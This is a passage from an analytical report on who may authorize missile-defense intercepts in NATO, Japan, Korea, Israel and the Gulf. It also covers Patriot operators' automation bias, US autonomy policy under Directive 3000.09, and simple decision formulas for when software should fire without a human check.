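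Civil defense also remains a national responsibility. NATO passes on early warning of missile launches, and each country's authorities alert their own population and deal with the damage.

### The intercepts over Turkey in 2026

A real attack tested NATO's procedures on March 4, 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel. NATO forces in the eastern Mediterranean destroyed a ballistic missile heading from Iran toward Turkey.

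Colonel Martin O'Donnell, a spokesman for the Supreme Allied Commander's headquarters, gave the fullest official account (O'Donnell, 2026, in *NATO Increases Alliance-Wide Ballistic Missile Defence Posture*). He said NATO personnel took less than ten minutes to identify the missile, confirm its trajectory, alert defenses on land and at sea, and launch an interceptor. That may be nearly the missile's whole flight, and we can't tell from it how long anyone took to decide. He did not name the unit that fired or the officer who authorized the shot.

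On the day of the intercept, the commander of Air Command raised the readiness of missile defenses across the alliance and recommended keeping it at that level. The Supreme Allied Commander agreed. The Council discussed the change the next day and supported it unanimously. So the military chain could both fire and change its posture before the ambassadors met.

The intercept also did not depend on Article 5, which treats an attack on one member as an attack on all. "Nobody's talking about Article 5," Rutte told Reuters the next day (Gray (2026)). The authority to stop a missile comes from the standing air defense mission, which runs in peacetime, whereas invoking Article 5 is a political decision that governments can make days later or not at all.

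The missile's intended target is unclear. Iran denied firing at Turkey, according to Airforce Technology's *Nato raises defence posture after intercepting missile aimed at Türkiye* (2026). A Turkish official told the French news agency AFP that the missile was probably aimed at a military base on Cyprus and had veered off course (The Daily Beast's *NATO System Shoots Down Iranian Missile Heading for Europe*). The intended target matters little to a crew, because a missile that strays toward a Turkish town is as dangerous as one aimed there. If it had stayed on course for Cyprus, the crew would have faced a harder question, because Cyprus is not in NATO. The rules would have had to specify whether the alliance should stop a missile bound for a non-member. NATO's mission covers allied forces as well as territory, so the answer might have depended on whose troops were at the base.

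NATO units intercepted another missile by March 9, according to the Associated Press' *NATO defenses shoot down ballistic missile in Turkey* (2026). By August a NATO official counted four Iranian missiles stopped on their way to Turkey in separate incidents, according to Akhbaar24's Arabic-language report *الناتو يعترض 4 صواريخ إيرانية استهدفت تركيا*. These interceptions show that the chain of authority works against single missiles. They are weaker evidence of how it would work against a salvo, when several nations' ships and batteries would have to divide the targets among themselves.

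### Who controls Aegis Ashore

American sailors operate the Aegis Ashore sites at Deveselu in Romania and Redzikowo in Poland, but official descriptions of who controls them seem to conflict.

The U.S. State Department's *Agreement Between the United States of America and Romania* (2011) gives the United States "exclusive command and control" of the system at Deveselu. *AEGIS Ashore Romania Celebrates Five Years of BMD Contribution to NATO* (Thomas, 2021), a U.S. Navy announcement, dates the site's shift to NATO command and control to August 2016. It also describes the site as under the operational control of the U.S. Sixth Fleet, through a task force in Naples. NATO (2021) described the United States as operating the site on the alliance's behalf.

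The most likely explanation is that the two chains of command cover different things. The U.S. Navy commands the sailors, the equipment and the site's daily operations, while NATO directs the defense of Europe under the Council's rules. Daalder said in 2012 that the Aegis ships could come under NATO operational control "when necessary in a crisis" and would otherwise do other work for the U.S. Navy. A fixed site that only does missile defense has less reason to switch between the two chains.

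The two chains also meet in one person, because the Supreme Allied Commander heads U.S. European Command as well and could send an order to fire through either headquarters. This would cause problems only if Washington and the Council disagreed, for instance if the United States wanted to stop a missile that was outside the Council's rules. The Romanian agreement limits the system to individual and collective self-defense and names no enemy. Together with the word "exclusive", that suggests the United States kept the right to fire on its own.

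Romania owns the base, and a Romanian officer commands it. Inside it is a fenced-off facility, with the radar and interceptors, where the American senior representative has exclusive authority. Romania has several rights there:

- Every six months, the United States must give Romania a written description of the system's elements, including the interceptors, and the number of its personnel at the base. It must also give 30 days' notice of major modifications.
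- Romania can ask for consultations about the system at any time, including about the consequences of an intercept.
- The United States must supply a live picture of the missiles that the system is tracking, their origin and predicted impact, and any engagement from Romanian soil.

The agreement's article on command and control gives Romania no power to approve or stop a launch. Romania can influence the command arrangements beforehand, because the agreement requires them to go through the Council, where Romania can object like any other member.

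The Polish site probably works in a similar way. The U.S. State Department's *Ballistic Missile Defense Agreement* (2008) provided for an American-operated site. A 2010 protocol replaced the planned interceptors with Aegis Ashore and added a command facility, but did not address who gives the order to fire. The blog still4hill reproduces the text in *Secretary Clinton's Remarks at the Ballistic Missile Defense Agreement Amendment Signing Ceremony* (2010). Poland's own Patriot batteries, with their IBCS command posts, are separate and under Polish command.

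### Debris and overflight

Debris from the missile intercepted on March 4 fell in the Dörtyol district of southeastern Turkey, and no casualties were reported. A successful intercept may therefore still drop wreckage on the country it protects or on a neighbor.

The wreckage mostly keeps moving in the missile's direction. Suppose an interceptor hits a missile 100 kilometers up while it is moving level at two kilometers per second. Ignoring air resistance, the pieces take about 143 seconds to fall and travel another 290 kilometers. An intercept over one country can thus scatter debris across the next, and an earlier or later shot would change which country it lands on. No crew could consult the governments involved in time. This is one of the risks that members have to accept in advance under the "equitable sharing of risks and burdens" in NATO's policy.

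Under the Romanian agreement, Romania restricts the airspace over the base and controls the use of nearby land, using data that the United States supplies. An SM-3 later climbs above the atmosphere into outer space, where no country has sovereignty. The March 4 missile had crossed Iraq and Syria.

### Japan's standing order

In Japan, Article 82-3 of the Self-Defense Forces Act lets the defense minister order the armed forces to destroy ballistic missiles headed for the country, along with other incoming objects whose fall could do serious damage. The Diet, Japan's parliament, passed the original version in July 2005.

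The minister normally needs the prime minister's approval first. The law also provides for an emergency in which there are no clear signs of a launch and no time to ask, The Japan Times reported in *Defense chief given intercept role*. The minister can then use procedures the prime minister approved beforehand, and must set a period for the order. Because the law treats an intercept as protection against a falling object, the minister need not wait for the government to declare that Japan is under attack.

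The time limits explain why the order has to be given in advance. A missile from North Korea reaches Tokyo in about nine minutes. Suppose, for illustration, that an Aegis ship has a firm track after two minutes, that it must intercept the missile in space by minute eight, and that its interceptor takes three minutes to get there. The ship must launch by minute five, which leaves three minutes for the minister to reach the prime minister, explain the situation, get an answer and pass the order to the fleet.

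For years the government issued orders when a launch seemed near. Japan had time to prepare in 2009 because North Korea announced that it would launch a satellite, but there is no such notice before a launch from a mobile launcher. In August 2016 a North Korean missile landed in waters off Japan when no order was in force, and the government then planned to keep one in effect permanently, according to *JSDF’s current order to shoot down incoming N. Korean missile* on the blog Alert 5. Because the law requires an end date, the minister has to keep renewing the order to make it permanent in practice.

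The standing order is a form of pre-delegation, because politicians have already approved the interception on the condition that the missile is coming toward Japan. The order does not require certainty. According to Arab News Japan, it applies if people fear that the missile will fall on Japanese territory or territorial waters. Territorial waters extend about 22 kilometers from the coast, so a missile that software predicts will land 30 kilometers offshore could still qualify if the prediction may be wrong by 20 kilometers. The forces may intercept the missile over the high seas, before it reaches Japan.

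### The network and the joint command

Japan can intercept a missile above the atmosphere from its eight Aegis destroyers or, if that fails, near the target with Patriot batteries that fire PAC-3 interceptors. The Japan Aerospace Defense Ground Environment (JADGE), an air defense network, connects and coordinates the two layers. When an order to destroy missiles is in force, one officer commands both layers through JADGE, according to the Japanese Ministry of Defense's *Integrated Air and Missile Defense*.

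Until March 2025, that officer was the air force general who led the Air Defense Command. On March 24, 2025, Japan set up a permanent Joint Operations Command over all three services, and its commander now takes charge of the ships and batteries for this mission. He acts on the minister's orders, according to the Ministry of Defense's *2025 Defense White Paper* (2025), so the reform changed who directs the battle but not who can permit it. The command's second leader, Admiral Tateki Tawara, took over in March 2026 (JSDF Joint Operations Command (2026)).

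American destroyers and Patriot batteries in Japan are under American command. A Japanese destroyer and an American one might both be able to hit a missile bound for Tokyo, but neither captain can order the other to fire or hold fire, so the allies need to divide targets in advance. Japanese and American forces practiced missile defense together in February 2026, with the new command taking part from Japan and others joining from bases as far away as Hawaii (Japan's Ministry of Defense, 2026).

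Japan also counts counterstrikes on enemy territory as part of its missile defense. The standing order covers missiles on their way to Japan, so an attack on the launcher needs a separate decision.

### When Japan may defend American territory

Japan's standing order does not cover a missile bound for Guam or Hawaii. When North Korea fired missiles over northern Japan in 2017, Japan did not try to intercept them.

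Japan may still stop such a missile under the right of collective self-defense, but only if it meets the conditions in security laws passed in 2015. An attack on a country with close ties to Japan must threaten Japan's own survival, which the law calls a "survival-threatening situation". There must also be no other suitable way to repel the attack, and Japan may use only the minimum force necessary. The prime minister can then issue a Defense Operation order, which in principle needs the Diet's prior approval, according to the Japanese Ministry of Defense's *Defense of Japan 2020* (2020).

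A missile from North Korea would reach Guam in about 16 minutes. The law allows the Diet to approve an urgent order afterward, but the Cabinet would still have to decide within minutes that Japan's survival was at stake. Japan could realistically intercept a missile bound for Guam mainly if a crisis was already under way and the government had made that decision. In a surprise attack, Japan could be tracking the missile and have an interceptor within reach but no lawful order to use it.

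Geography further limits which missiles Japan could intercept. The shortest path from North Korea to Guam crosses western Japan, within reach of nearby ships. Missiles headed for the continental United States fly far to the north, over Russia and the Arctic, where a Japanese destroyer in home waters has little chance of hitting them.

### South Korea, Israel and the Gulf

In peacetime, engagement authority in South Korea depends mostly on which country operates the battery. South Korean officers control their own Patriot and other air defense batteries, and Americans operate the THAAD battery at Seongju, which arrived in 2017. In war, the allied Combined Forces Command, led by an American general with a South Korean deputy, would take operational control of the South Korean forces assigned to it. The two governments have long planned to give that command to a South Korean general. Seongju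 is too far south for its interceptors to protect Seoul, so the capital depends on lower-altitude batteries, many of them with South Korean crews, and the authority to fire those batteries matters more to its defense than the authority to fire THAAD.

Israel and the United States fight alongside each other without a shared command like the one in Korea. Israel runs its own interceptors. American troops have operated an AN/TPY-2 radar in the Negev desert since 2008, and an American THAAD battery arrived with its crew in October 2024. American destroyers also fired at Iranian missiles headed for Israel that year. The authority to defend an ally had been unclear in 2009. The destroyers evidently had it by 2024, though their orders are secret.

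In the Gulf, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have bought their own THAAD batteries, while American Patriot crews protect American bases, as they did at Al Udeid in June 2025. In January 2022, American and Emirati crews both fired at Houthi missiles heading for Abu Dhabi. The American and Gulf governments have separate chains of command, so they too need a plan for dividing targets.

### The arrangements compared

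| Arrangement | Who authorizes | How far in advance | Which threats | Who has a veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO | The Council agrees the rules; the Supreme Allied Commander and officers below him apply them | Before any attack | Ballistic missiles that threaten allied people, territory or forces | Any member, while the Council is writing the rules |
| Aegis Ashore in Romania | American officers, under arrangements that pass through the Council | Before any attack | Missiles that threaten Romania or the rest of NATO Europe | The United States over a launch; Romania only through the Council |
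| Japan, missile bound for Japan | The defense minister, with the prime minister's approval | A standing order, renewed | Missiles and other falling objects that may damage Japan | The prime minister, by refusing approval |
| Japan, missile bound for U.S. territory | The prime minister, by a Defense Operation order | During a crisis | Attacks on a close partner that threaten Japan's survival | The Diet, in principle beforehand |
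| South Korea | Each country's officers in peacetime; a combined command in war | Not public | Mainly North Korean missiles | Each government over its own crews in peacetime |
| American crews in Israel and the Gulf | The American chain of command | Before the attack at Al Udeid; otherwise not public | Missiles bound for the places they defend | The United States; any veto for the host is not public |

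Japan can change its permission to engage fastest, because the change needs approval from only a minister and the prime minister. In NATO, a commander can raise readiness within hours, but loosening the rules requires the consent of all 32 member governments. The time needed to get that consent would matter most if a war brought a threat not anticipated in the rules, such as a missile crossing NATO territory on its way to a country outside the alliance.

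## What operators can do when the software leads

If the software makes a mistake during an engagement, the operator at the console is usually the last person who can stop the shot. Engineers call this role supervisory control. A computer runs the process, and the operator instructs it, watches it and steps in when necessary. The arrangement works only if the operator can recognize a mistake and act in time.

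The Army relied on Patriot operators to do this without finding out whether they could. Tests before 2003 had shown that Patriot's software sometimes misclassified the objects it was tracking. According to Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, the developers assumed that operators would compensate, but nobody verified this in testing, and crews did not learn about the errors in training. (MANPRINT is the Army's program for fitting equipment to the people who use it.)

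Designers automate a task because they think a computer will do it better than a person, then ask a person to notice when the computer gets it wrong. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) call this a Catch-22 in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*.

### What a veto is worth

The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in March 2003 had less than ten seconds to decide, according to Hawley. Even an alert, expert crew would not have had time for the full check that Bertuccelli describes.

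When a crew does have time, the value of its veto depends on how often the software is wrong. Suppose the software labels 1,000 tracks as hostile missiles, and the operator stops 80 percent of the mistaken engagements but also 2 percent of those against real missiles.

| Labels that are correct | Mistaken engagements stopped | Real missiles wrongly spared |
|---|---|---|
| 99 percent | 8 of 10 | about 20 of 990 |
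| 90 percent | 80 of 100 | 18 of 900 |

If the software is right 99 percent of the time, the operator's veto is worthwhile only if a mistaken shot is at least two and a half times as bad as a withheld one. It probably is if the false target is a friendly jet, but not if it is an empty fuel tank. If the software is right 90 percent of the time, the veto is worthwhile even if a mistaken shot is only a quarter as bad.

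### How supervision fails

People are poor at watching for rare events. American Patriot units engaged only 11 targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, so nearly all their watches passed without a shot. For the Army-sponsored study *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019) interviewed 29 Patriot crew members, trainers and evaluators. Operators typically work 12- to 24-hour shifts on deployment but rarely in training at home, so they get little practice at staying alert. The more experienced soldiers linked fading attention to greater reliance on the software.

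*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, even when other information contradicts it. The crew that shot down the Tornado acted on the software's wrong label. Hawley describes a Patriot culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." Good software can make the problem worse, because operators who have seen it succeed many times check it less carefully.

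Operators can also lose skills they don't use, or never learn them. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) lists skill decay and loss of situational awareness as the two main problems of supervisory control. Software that filters the data may hide the cues a beginner would use to learn to judge tracks. An air defense crew that has always relied on the software's labels has little practice at identifying an aircraft by its speed, height and heading. The crew may need that skill if the data link fails, as it did on the night the Gettysburg fired on American jets.

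Mode confusion occurs when operators misunderstand what the system will do next. In April 2003, for example, an order to ready the launchers led to the loss of the F/A-18. Interviewees told Drzymala and colleagues that operators may change a setting and forget to return to the right mode, or may turn off or ignore alerts. Some thought training had dealt with the problem, but others warned that it could still lead to a friendly shootdown.

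Each interviewee also ranked eight problems by how much they could harm the mission. The table shows each problem's average score across the 26 rankings used, where 8 is the most harmful.

| Problem | Average score |
|---|---|
| Incomplete understanding of how the system works | 6.9 |
| Failing to understand and combine critical information | 5.6 |
| Not understanding one's own role in the battle | 5.1 |
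| Fixing attention on one thing | 4.8 |
| Losing track of the mode | 4.3 |
| Identifying tracks | 3.8 |
| Automation bias | 3.0 |
| Doing two people's jobs at once | 2.8 |

Most of the soldiers said they ranked automation bias low because their training had stressed its consequences so heavily that they would not simply accept a recommendation to fire. But people are poor judges of their own bias. The warrant officers, the Army's technical specialists, worried more about automation bias than the others, though the groups were too small for a reliable comparison.

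### What the Army laboratory found

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defense center at Fort Bliss, asked the Army Research Laboratory to look into the 2003 shootdowns. He was troubled by what he called operators' "lack of vigilance" and "absolute trust in automation." Hawley's team spent the summer and fall reading investigation records, interviewing experts and watching crews train.

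The team traced the operators' behavior to decisions others had made years earlier. It faulted the design of the automation, trainers for teaching fixed drills, and the Army for tending to put inexperienced people in key posts at the battery and battalion consoles. The Army's own board of inquiry called Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard."

The team recommended changing operators' roles so that soldiers actually made the firing decisions, and reconsidering how much expertise the job required. In November 2004 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, also called for more operator control and for training that included "unbriefed surprises."

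Hawley gives the error rate as 18 percent, since two of the 11 engagements in 2003 hit friendly aircraft. With so few engagements, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 52 percent. The figure also does not measure the risk to each flight, because coalition aircraft flew tens of thousands of sorties and Patriot units engaged almost none of them.

### Training time and crew experience

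Hawley and colleagues compared the time it took to qualify for Patriot's consoles with two similar jobs.

| Job | Time to qualify |
|---|---|
| U.S. Patriot tactical control officer | about 8 months |
| U.S. Patriot tactical control assistant | about 9 months |
| Israeli Patriot tactical control officer | at least 31 months |
| U.S. air traffic controller for long-distance flights | 28 to 40 months |

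The American figures are estimates from experts around 2005 and assume the shortest on-the-job training. The assistant's time also included a 19-week course, more than half of which covered maintenance. The Israeli figure includes courses and service in the unit as a sergeant and then as a junior officer. During alerts, Israeli shelters had a crew of three officers, while American shelters had only one officer.

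The team also cited a rule of thumb that a novice needs at least 5,000 hours of practice, or two years of full-time work, to become an entry-level expert. That figure did not come from Patriot crews. The comparison shows that other organizations thought similar work needed much more preparation, but not how many mistaken shots the extra time would prevent.

In Hawley and Mares (2007), *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, soldiers describe Table VIII, the Army's entry-level certification for Patriot crews, as a "learners permit." One battalion required new soldiers to reach it within 180 days of arrival and to pass the most advanced level within 270. A crew certified at the entry level could handle an ordinary air battle but might struggle when the air picture was misleading.

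### What the Army changed

In 2006 the Army tested Post-Deployment Build 6, new Patriot software meant to correct many of the faults exposed in 2003. Hawley's team watched the preparation and found that soldiers were completing their training events without reaching the required performance. During the test, dropped or wrongly matched tracks and simulated friendly shootdowns were still "all-too-frequent," Hawley reported. The Army's evaluators concluded that the software demanded more of operators than Army training provided, but the request to release it mostly omitted these problems.

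The test also included a trial of a Fire Coordination Center, a larger battalion command post modeled partly on the combat information center of an Aegis ship. If it worked, its crew would take over firing decisions from the two people at a battery's consoles. By 2007 the Army was planning revised courses with more supervised practice and feedback, and better preparation for crews taking part in tests.

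Since then, Patriot has gained the Weapon Safe control, training has changed, and IBCS has begun to replace the old command posts, so the error rates from 2003 and 2006 are poor estimates of how today's crews would perform. The 2019 interviews suggest that crews know more about automation bias, but soldiers still described training that focused on procedures. They said they learned much of how the system worked by studying it on their own during deployments.

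### What experiments can add

Little controlled research exists on automation bias in the armed forces, and public error rates for Patriot crews in simulators are especially scarce. In a May 2025 survey experiment, 236 West Point cadets made decisions in a hypothetical mission with help from an algorithm or a human analyst. The comparison group was 702 members of the public in nine countries. Cadets are closer to future crews than most research subjects, but a survey cannot show how someone reacts after ten hours at a console.

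Results from other fields are mixed on whether experience protects people from relying too much on automation. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* reports that less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow an AI system's recommendations, but that experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to miss problems their automation had not flagged. People may also trust software too little. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, note that research on "algorithm aversion" finds people more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rise. A missile defense crew with that tendency might veto good shots.

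### Has human control become nominal?

Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, take the criticism further than the Army researchers, arguing that human control of air defenses is now "meaningless" in some situations because the systems are too fast and complex for operators to deliberate. They also argue that each transfer of tasks to machines has left people with less to control. They cataloged automated features in 28 air defense systems and studied cases in which air defenses shot down airliners or friendly military aircraft.

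More broadly, Bode and Watts worry that governments have come to accept a small role for the operator as normal without ever openly deciding to. This could weaken United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, in which many participants want a rule requiring "meaningful human control." Bode and Watts want binding international law to require that operators understand how the system chooses targets, understand the situation, and be able to question the system's choice.

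Whether missile defenses meet the conditions depends on the system and the attack. A homeland defense crew may have several minutes to examine a track, while a Patriot crew with ten seconds can at best stop a shot that looks obviously wrong. Bode and Watts therefore have a strong case about fast engagements in automatic mode, but "meaningless" does not describe human control in homeland defense well.

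These case studies are all failures, so they cannot show how often supervision succeeds. One is the Vincennes's shootdown of an Iranian airliner in 1988. The Navy's investigation found that the Aegis data had correctly shown the aircraft climbing while some of the crew reported it descending. More trust in that data might have saved the airliner.

Defenders of automation reply that it stops missiles no crew could stop by hand. Hawley and colleagues accepted this argument in 2005, noting that Patriot had engaged Iraqi ballistic missiles in a fully automatic mode, with operators monitoring, in the 1991 and 2003 wars. In 2003, nine of its 11 engagements were successes against ballistic missiles. The 1991 record supports the argument much less, because GAO later found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in only about 9 percent of engagements. Neither war shows how many missiles a crew in semi-automatic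 mode would have stopped. The argument is most convincing for large salvos, which leave a crew only seconds for each missile.

Another reply, with thinner evidence, is that well-trained crews do override the software. The soldiers interviewed in 2019 said they would question it, but no public record shows how often crews do so in combat, or how often they are right. CSET's summary of the 2024 paper compares Patriot with Aegis and concludes that doctrine, training and certification can reduce automation bias, although accidents remain possible. The Gettysburg shootdown was one such accident, and it happened in the Navy, the service with the tighter controls.

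### Showing how sure the software is

One remedy is to display the software's confidence in its label, as newer Aegis software does. Hawley and colleagues cite research finding that people can manage imperfect automation if they know in advance when and why it fails, but that automation correct less than 75 percent of the time can be worse than none.

The software's average accuracy would not help the crew much. Suppose 95 of 100 tracks are ordinary, and the software correctly labels 99.5 percent of those but only 60 percent of the five unusual ones. Its overall accuracy is 97.5 percent, but it falls below the 75 percent threshold on the unusual tracks, where the crew most needs a warning. The display has to show the software's confidence for each track, and engineers must have tested the software on enough similar tracks to know that the number is accurate.

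Explanations can mislead too. In an experiment, clinicians made less accurate diagnoses when they used a deliberately biased program, and adding explanations still left their accuracy about nine percentage points below its unaided level. A Patriot operator who reads a plausible explanation of a wrong label might likewise become more confident in the label.

### False tracks in training

Trainers can also include phantom missiles and mislabeled aircraft in exercises to give crews practice with rare errors. If trainers record the results, they can see how often each crew catches these errors.

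Hawley and Mares warn that simply replaying the errors of 2003 would teach crews to expect those errors. A scenario also loses its value after about three uses with the same group, because trainees learn how to beat it. Trainers therefore need many scenarios and instructors who can explain why a decision was wrong. Putting false tracks into live operations would be riskier, since a crew might dismiss a real missile as a drill.

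This training probably helps, but the Army reports give no before-and-after error rates for Patriot crews. The evidence for teamwork training, which might encourage someone to challenge a wrong label, is better. Hawley and Mares cite Army research finding that crew coordination training for helicopter and airplane crews worked as well as keeping the same people together, which matters to units whose crews change often.

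### Automating by type of threat

Patriot crews can already let the software fire at ballistic missiles while they decide on aircraft themselves. But this protects friendly aircraft only if the software labels them correctly. In both American shootdowns of friendly jets in 2003, the software had labeled the jet a missile, so this arrangement would not have protected either one.

Commanders could narrow the categories so that the software fires automatically at most missile tracks but needs the crew's approval for doubtful ones. Hawley and colleagues describe research in favor of such "situation-specific trust," but they doubt that even well-prepared operators could always apply it. If the software applies the rule, the operator has less to judge under pressure. However, the crew might have too little time to approve a shot at a real missile that the radar detected late.

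### Committing in stages

A crew can prepare the launcher, permit firing and then order the shot as separate decisions, so that it can correct a mistake in one before making the next. The F/A-18 case is the strongest argument for this approach, and Weapon Safe already applies it to Patriot.

Each extra step takes time. If a crew has ten seconds and must make two confirmations that take three seconds each, it has four seconds left to think. Crews can avoid most of that delay by completing the early steps before the attack, as the crews at Al Udeid did when they turned the launch key. No public trial has compared how often crews with and without Weapon Safe fire by mistake or fire too late.

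Remedies also depend on what the equipment allows. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy paper, argues that a system's design largely fixes the conditions for human oversight once the military has fielded it, and proposes requiring certification before the government awards a contract. Patriot's history shows why early design matters, but also why a single review would not be enough. The Army added Weapon Safe to a system already in the field. Over 25 years, upgrades gradually turned Patriot operators into supervisors, so a certification from the 1980s would not have covered the job they were doing by 2003. Evaluators would need to test crews again after each software update that changes what the operator has to notice or decide.

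## When software should be allowed to fire without asking

Better training and displays help only a crew that has time to use them. Without that time, commanders must either let the software fire unchecked or risk missing the chance to fire while someone checks. American policy gives them a lot of discretion. The right choice depends mostly on how likely the target is to be a real threat and how much harm a mistake would do.

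### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The current Department of Defense policy, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), distinguishes weapons by who selects the target. With a semi-autonomous weapon, an operator selects a target or a specific group of targets, and software may do the rest, including timing the launch and guiding the interceptor. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets by itself. It is "operator-supervised" if operators can end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage.

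By these definitions, Ground-based Midcourse Defense is probably semi-autonomous, because a person permits the engagement of each threat. A Patriot battery in automatic mode is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon.

DoD Directive 3000.09 requires that both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it sets no minimum. Scharre, who led the drafting group for the 2012 edition, notes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) that the phrase has not changed since then. A weapon must also finish its engagements within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it has to stop or ask an operator.

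New autonomous weapons normally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review for urgent military need.

Operator-supervised weapons do not need the review if they defend a staffed base, ship or vehicle against "time-critical or saturation attacks" and engage objects, not people. Scharre points out that the 2023 edition widened this exemption. The weapon previously had to be in the same place as people who could shut it down by hand, but now it can be elsewhere on a network. That suits IBCS, where a crew may control a launcher many kilometers away.

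The exemption also covers automatic fire at aircraft, which Scharre lists among the permitted targets. Patriot crews normally decide for themselves whether to fire at aircraft because of their own procedures and rules of engagement, not because the directive requires it.

The exemption covers only "local defense", which the directive does not define. A Patriot battery guarding an airfield clearly qualifies, but interceptors in orbit that guard a whole country probably do not, so an automatic mode for them would need the senior officials' approval.

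On June 5, 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The deadline passed on September 3, and no new edition appears to be public as of October. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle.

A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a rapid update could endanger American and allied forces. He asked what safeguards would apply if the new version shortened testing or reduced operators' ability to use their judgment. Congress may set its own rules. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defense bill in June that emphasizes human judgment but also urges the Pentagon to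 "maximize uses" of the technology.

### A rule for when to fire

The directive accepts that some mistaken shots will happen and asks the services to reduce them to an acceptable level while still carrying out the mission. It says that reducing them does not mean never firing. A simple formula shows what an acceptable level might be.

Let *q* be the probability that the target is a real threat, *p* the probability that the interceptor destroys it, and *L* the loss that a successful intercept would prevent. Let *C* be the average cost of launching at something harmless. Firing prevents an expected loss of *q × p × L* and carries an expected cost of *(1 − q) × C*. It is worthwhile when the first is larger than the second, which means:

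*q > C / (C + pL)*

The table gives the lowest *q* that justifies a shot.

| Cost of a wrongful launch | Interceptor works 90% of the time | Interceptor works 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| One-tenth of the loss averted (*C* = *L*/10) | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Equal to the loss averted (*C* = *L*) | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Three times the loss averted (*C* = 3*L*) | 0.77 | 0.86 |

Ballistic tracks usually belong in the top row because a mistaken shot normally wastes only an interceptor, so a 10 percent chance of a real threat is enough to justify firing. Aircraft belong nearer the bottom row because the target may be friendly or civilian. Crews therefore have good reason to allow automatic fire at ballistic missiles but not at aircraft.

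The low threshold for ballistic tracks is right only if mistakes rarely do serious harm. Suppose one in five tracks wrongly labeled as ballistic missiles leads to a shot at a friendly jet, with a loss of 3*L*, and each of the others leads to a loss of *L*/10. The average loss is then 0.68*L*, and the threshold rises from 0.10 to 0.43. Patriot's record in 2003 suggests that commanders should take this possibility seriously.

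The formula also leaves out the value of the interceptor when the target is real. A battery running out of interceptors should require a higher *q* or fire only to prevent larger losses.

If the threat is real, waiting usually raises *q* because the sensors collect more data, but it lowers *p* because less time is left to intercept. Suppose a crew is 70 percent sure that an aircraft is hostile and has an interceptor that would work 90 percent of the time. With *C* = 3*L*, the threshold is 0.77, so the crew should wait. Twenty seconds later it is 90 percent sure, but *p* has fallen to 0.6. The threshold has risen to 0.83, but the crew's certainty now exceeds it, so the crew should fire. If *p* had fallen below one-third, even 90 percent certainty would not have been enough.

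### When asking a person is worth the delay

The formula is the same whether a person or a program applies it. Asking an operator before firing makes sense only if the operator's check prevents more harm than the delay causes.

Suppose the software is right about 90 percent of its tracks. As in the earlier example, an operator who checks them stops 80 percent of the mistaken engagements and 2 percent of those against real threats. The table shows the average net benefit per track, as a share of *L*.

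| Who decides | *C* = *L*/10 | *C* = 3*L* |
|---|---|---|
| Software fires at once, *p* = 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Operator checks, *p* still 0.9 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Operator checks, *p* falls to 0.7 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Operator checks, *p* falls to 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.38 |

When a mistaken shot would do little harm, the check makes the outcome slightly worse even if it takes no time, because the operator sometimes stops the software from firing at a real missile. When a mistaken shot would do great harm, the check is worthwhile until the delay cuts *p* to about 0.65. Below that, the software should fire at once, even though it will sometimes hit a friendly aircraft.

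The result depends heavily on how well the operator catches mistaken shots. An operator who stopped only a quarter of them would justify only a much shorter delay. Training and displays therefore affect where automatic fire makes sense, as well as how well crews supervise it.

### Homeland defense

When a missile is heading for an American city, both *L* and *C* can be enormous. A wrongful launch could destroy another country's space rocket, or Russia could mistake the interceptor for an attack.

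The risk of shooting down a space rocket by mistake depends on when the defense has to fire. After the engines stop, software can usually tell a satellite from a warhead because a satellite's path does not lead back to the ground. While the engines are burning, a rocket bound for orbit can look much like an intercontinental missile. The American Physical Society's panel wanted 30 seconds of decision time partly to tell the two apart.

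Even accurate software would give mostly false alarms in peacetime. Suppose it tracks 100 foreign space launches a year and misclassifies one in 500 as an attack, which is 0.2 false alarms a year. If real attacks come once in 50 years, or 0.02 a year, the chance that an alarm is real is 0.02 ÷ 0.22, or 9 percent. In a crisis that made attacks a hundred times more likely, the same alarm would be real 91 percent of the time. The software cannot account for this difference unless somebody enters information about the crisis. Commanders who want automatic release should therefore turn it on only for limited periods when they have reason to expect an attack.

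Russia's reaction is harder to estimate. Interceptors from Alaska fly toward the paths of North Korean missiles, and some of those paths cross Russia. A kill vehicle that misses its target keeps going. Russian radar crews could see rockets rising toward them with no explanation. In January 1995 Russian radars detected a scientific rocket launched from Norway, and the alert reached President Yeltsin. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the notice never reached the radar crews. Historians disagree about how close Russia came to responding.

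Russia could misread a launch even when the missile it was aimed at was real. Call the expected cost of that misreading *S*. The defense pays it for every launch, so the rule becomes:

*q > (C + S) / (C + pL)*

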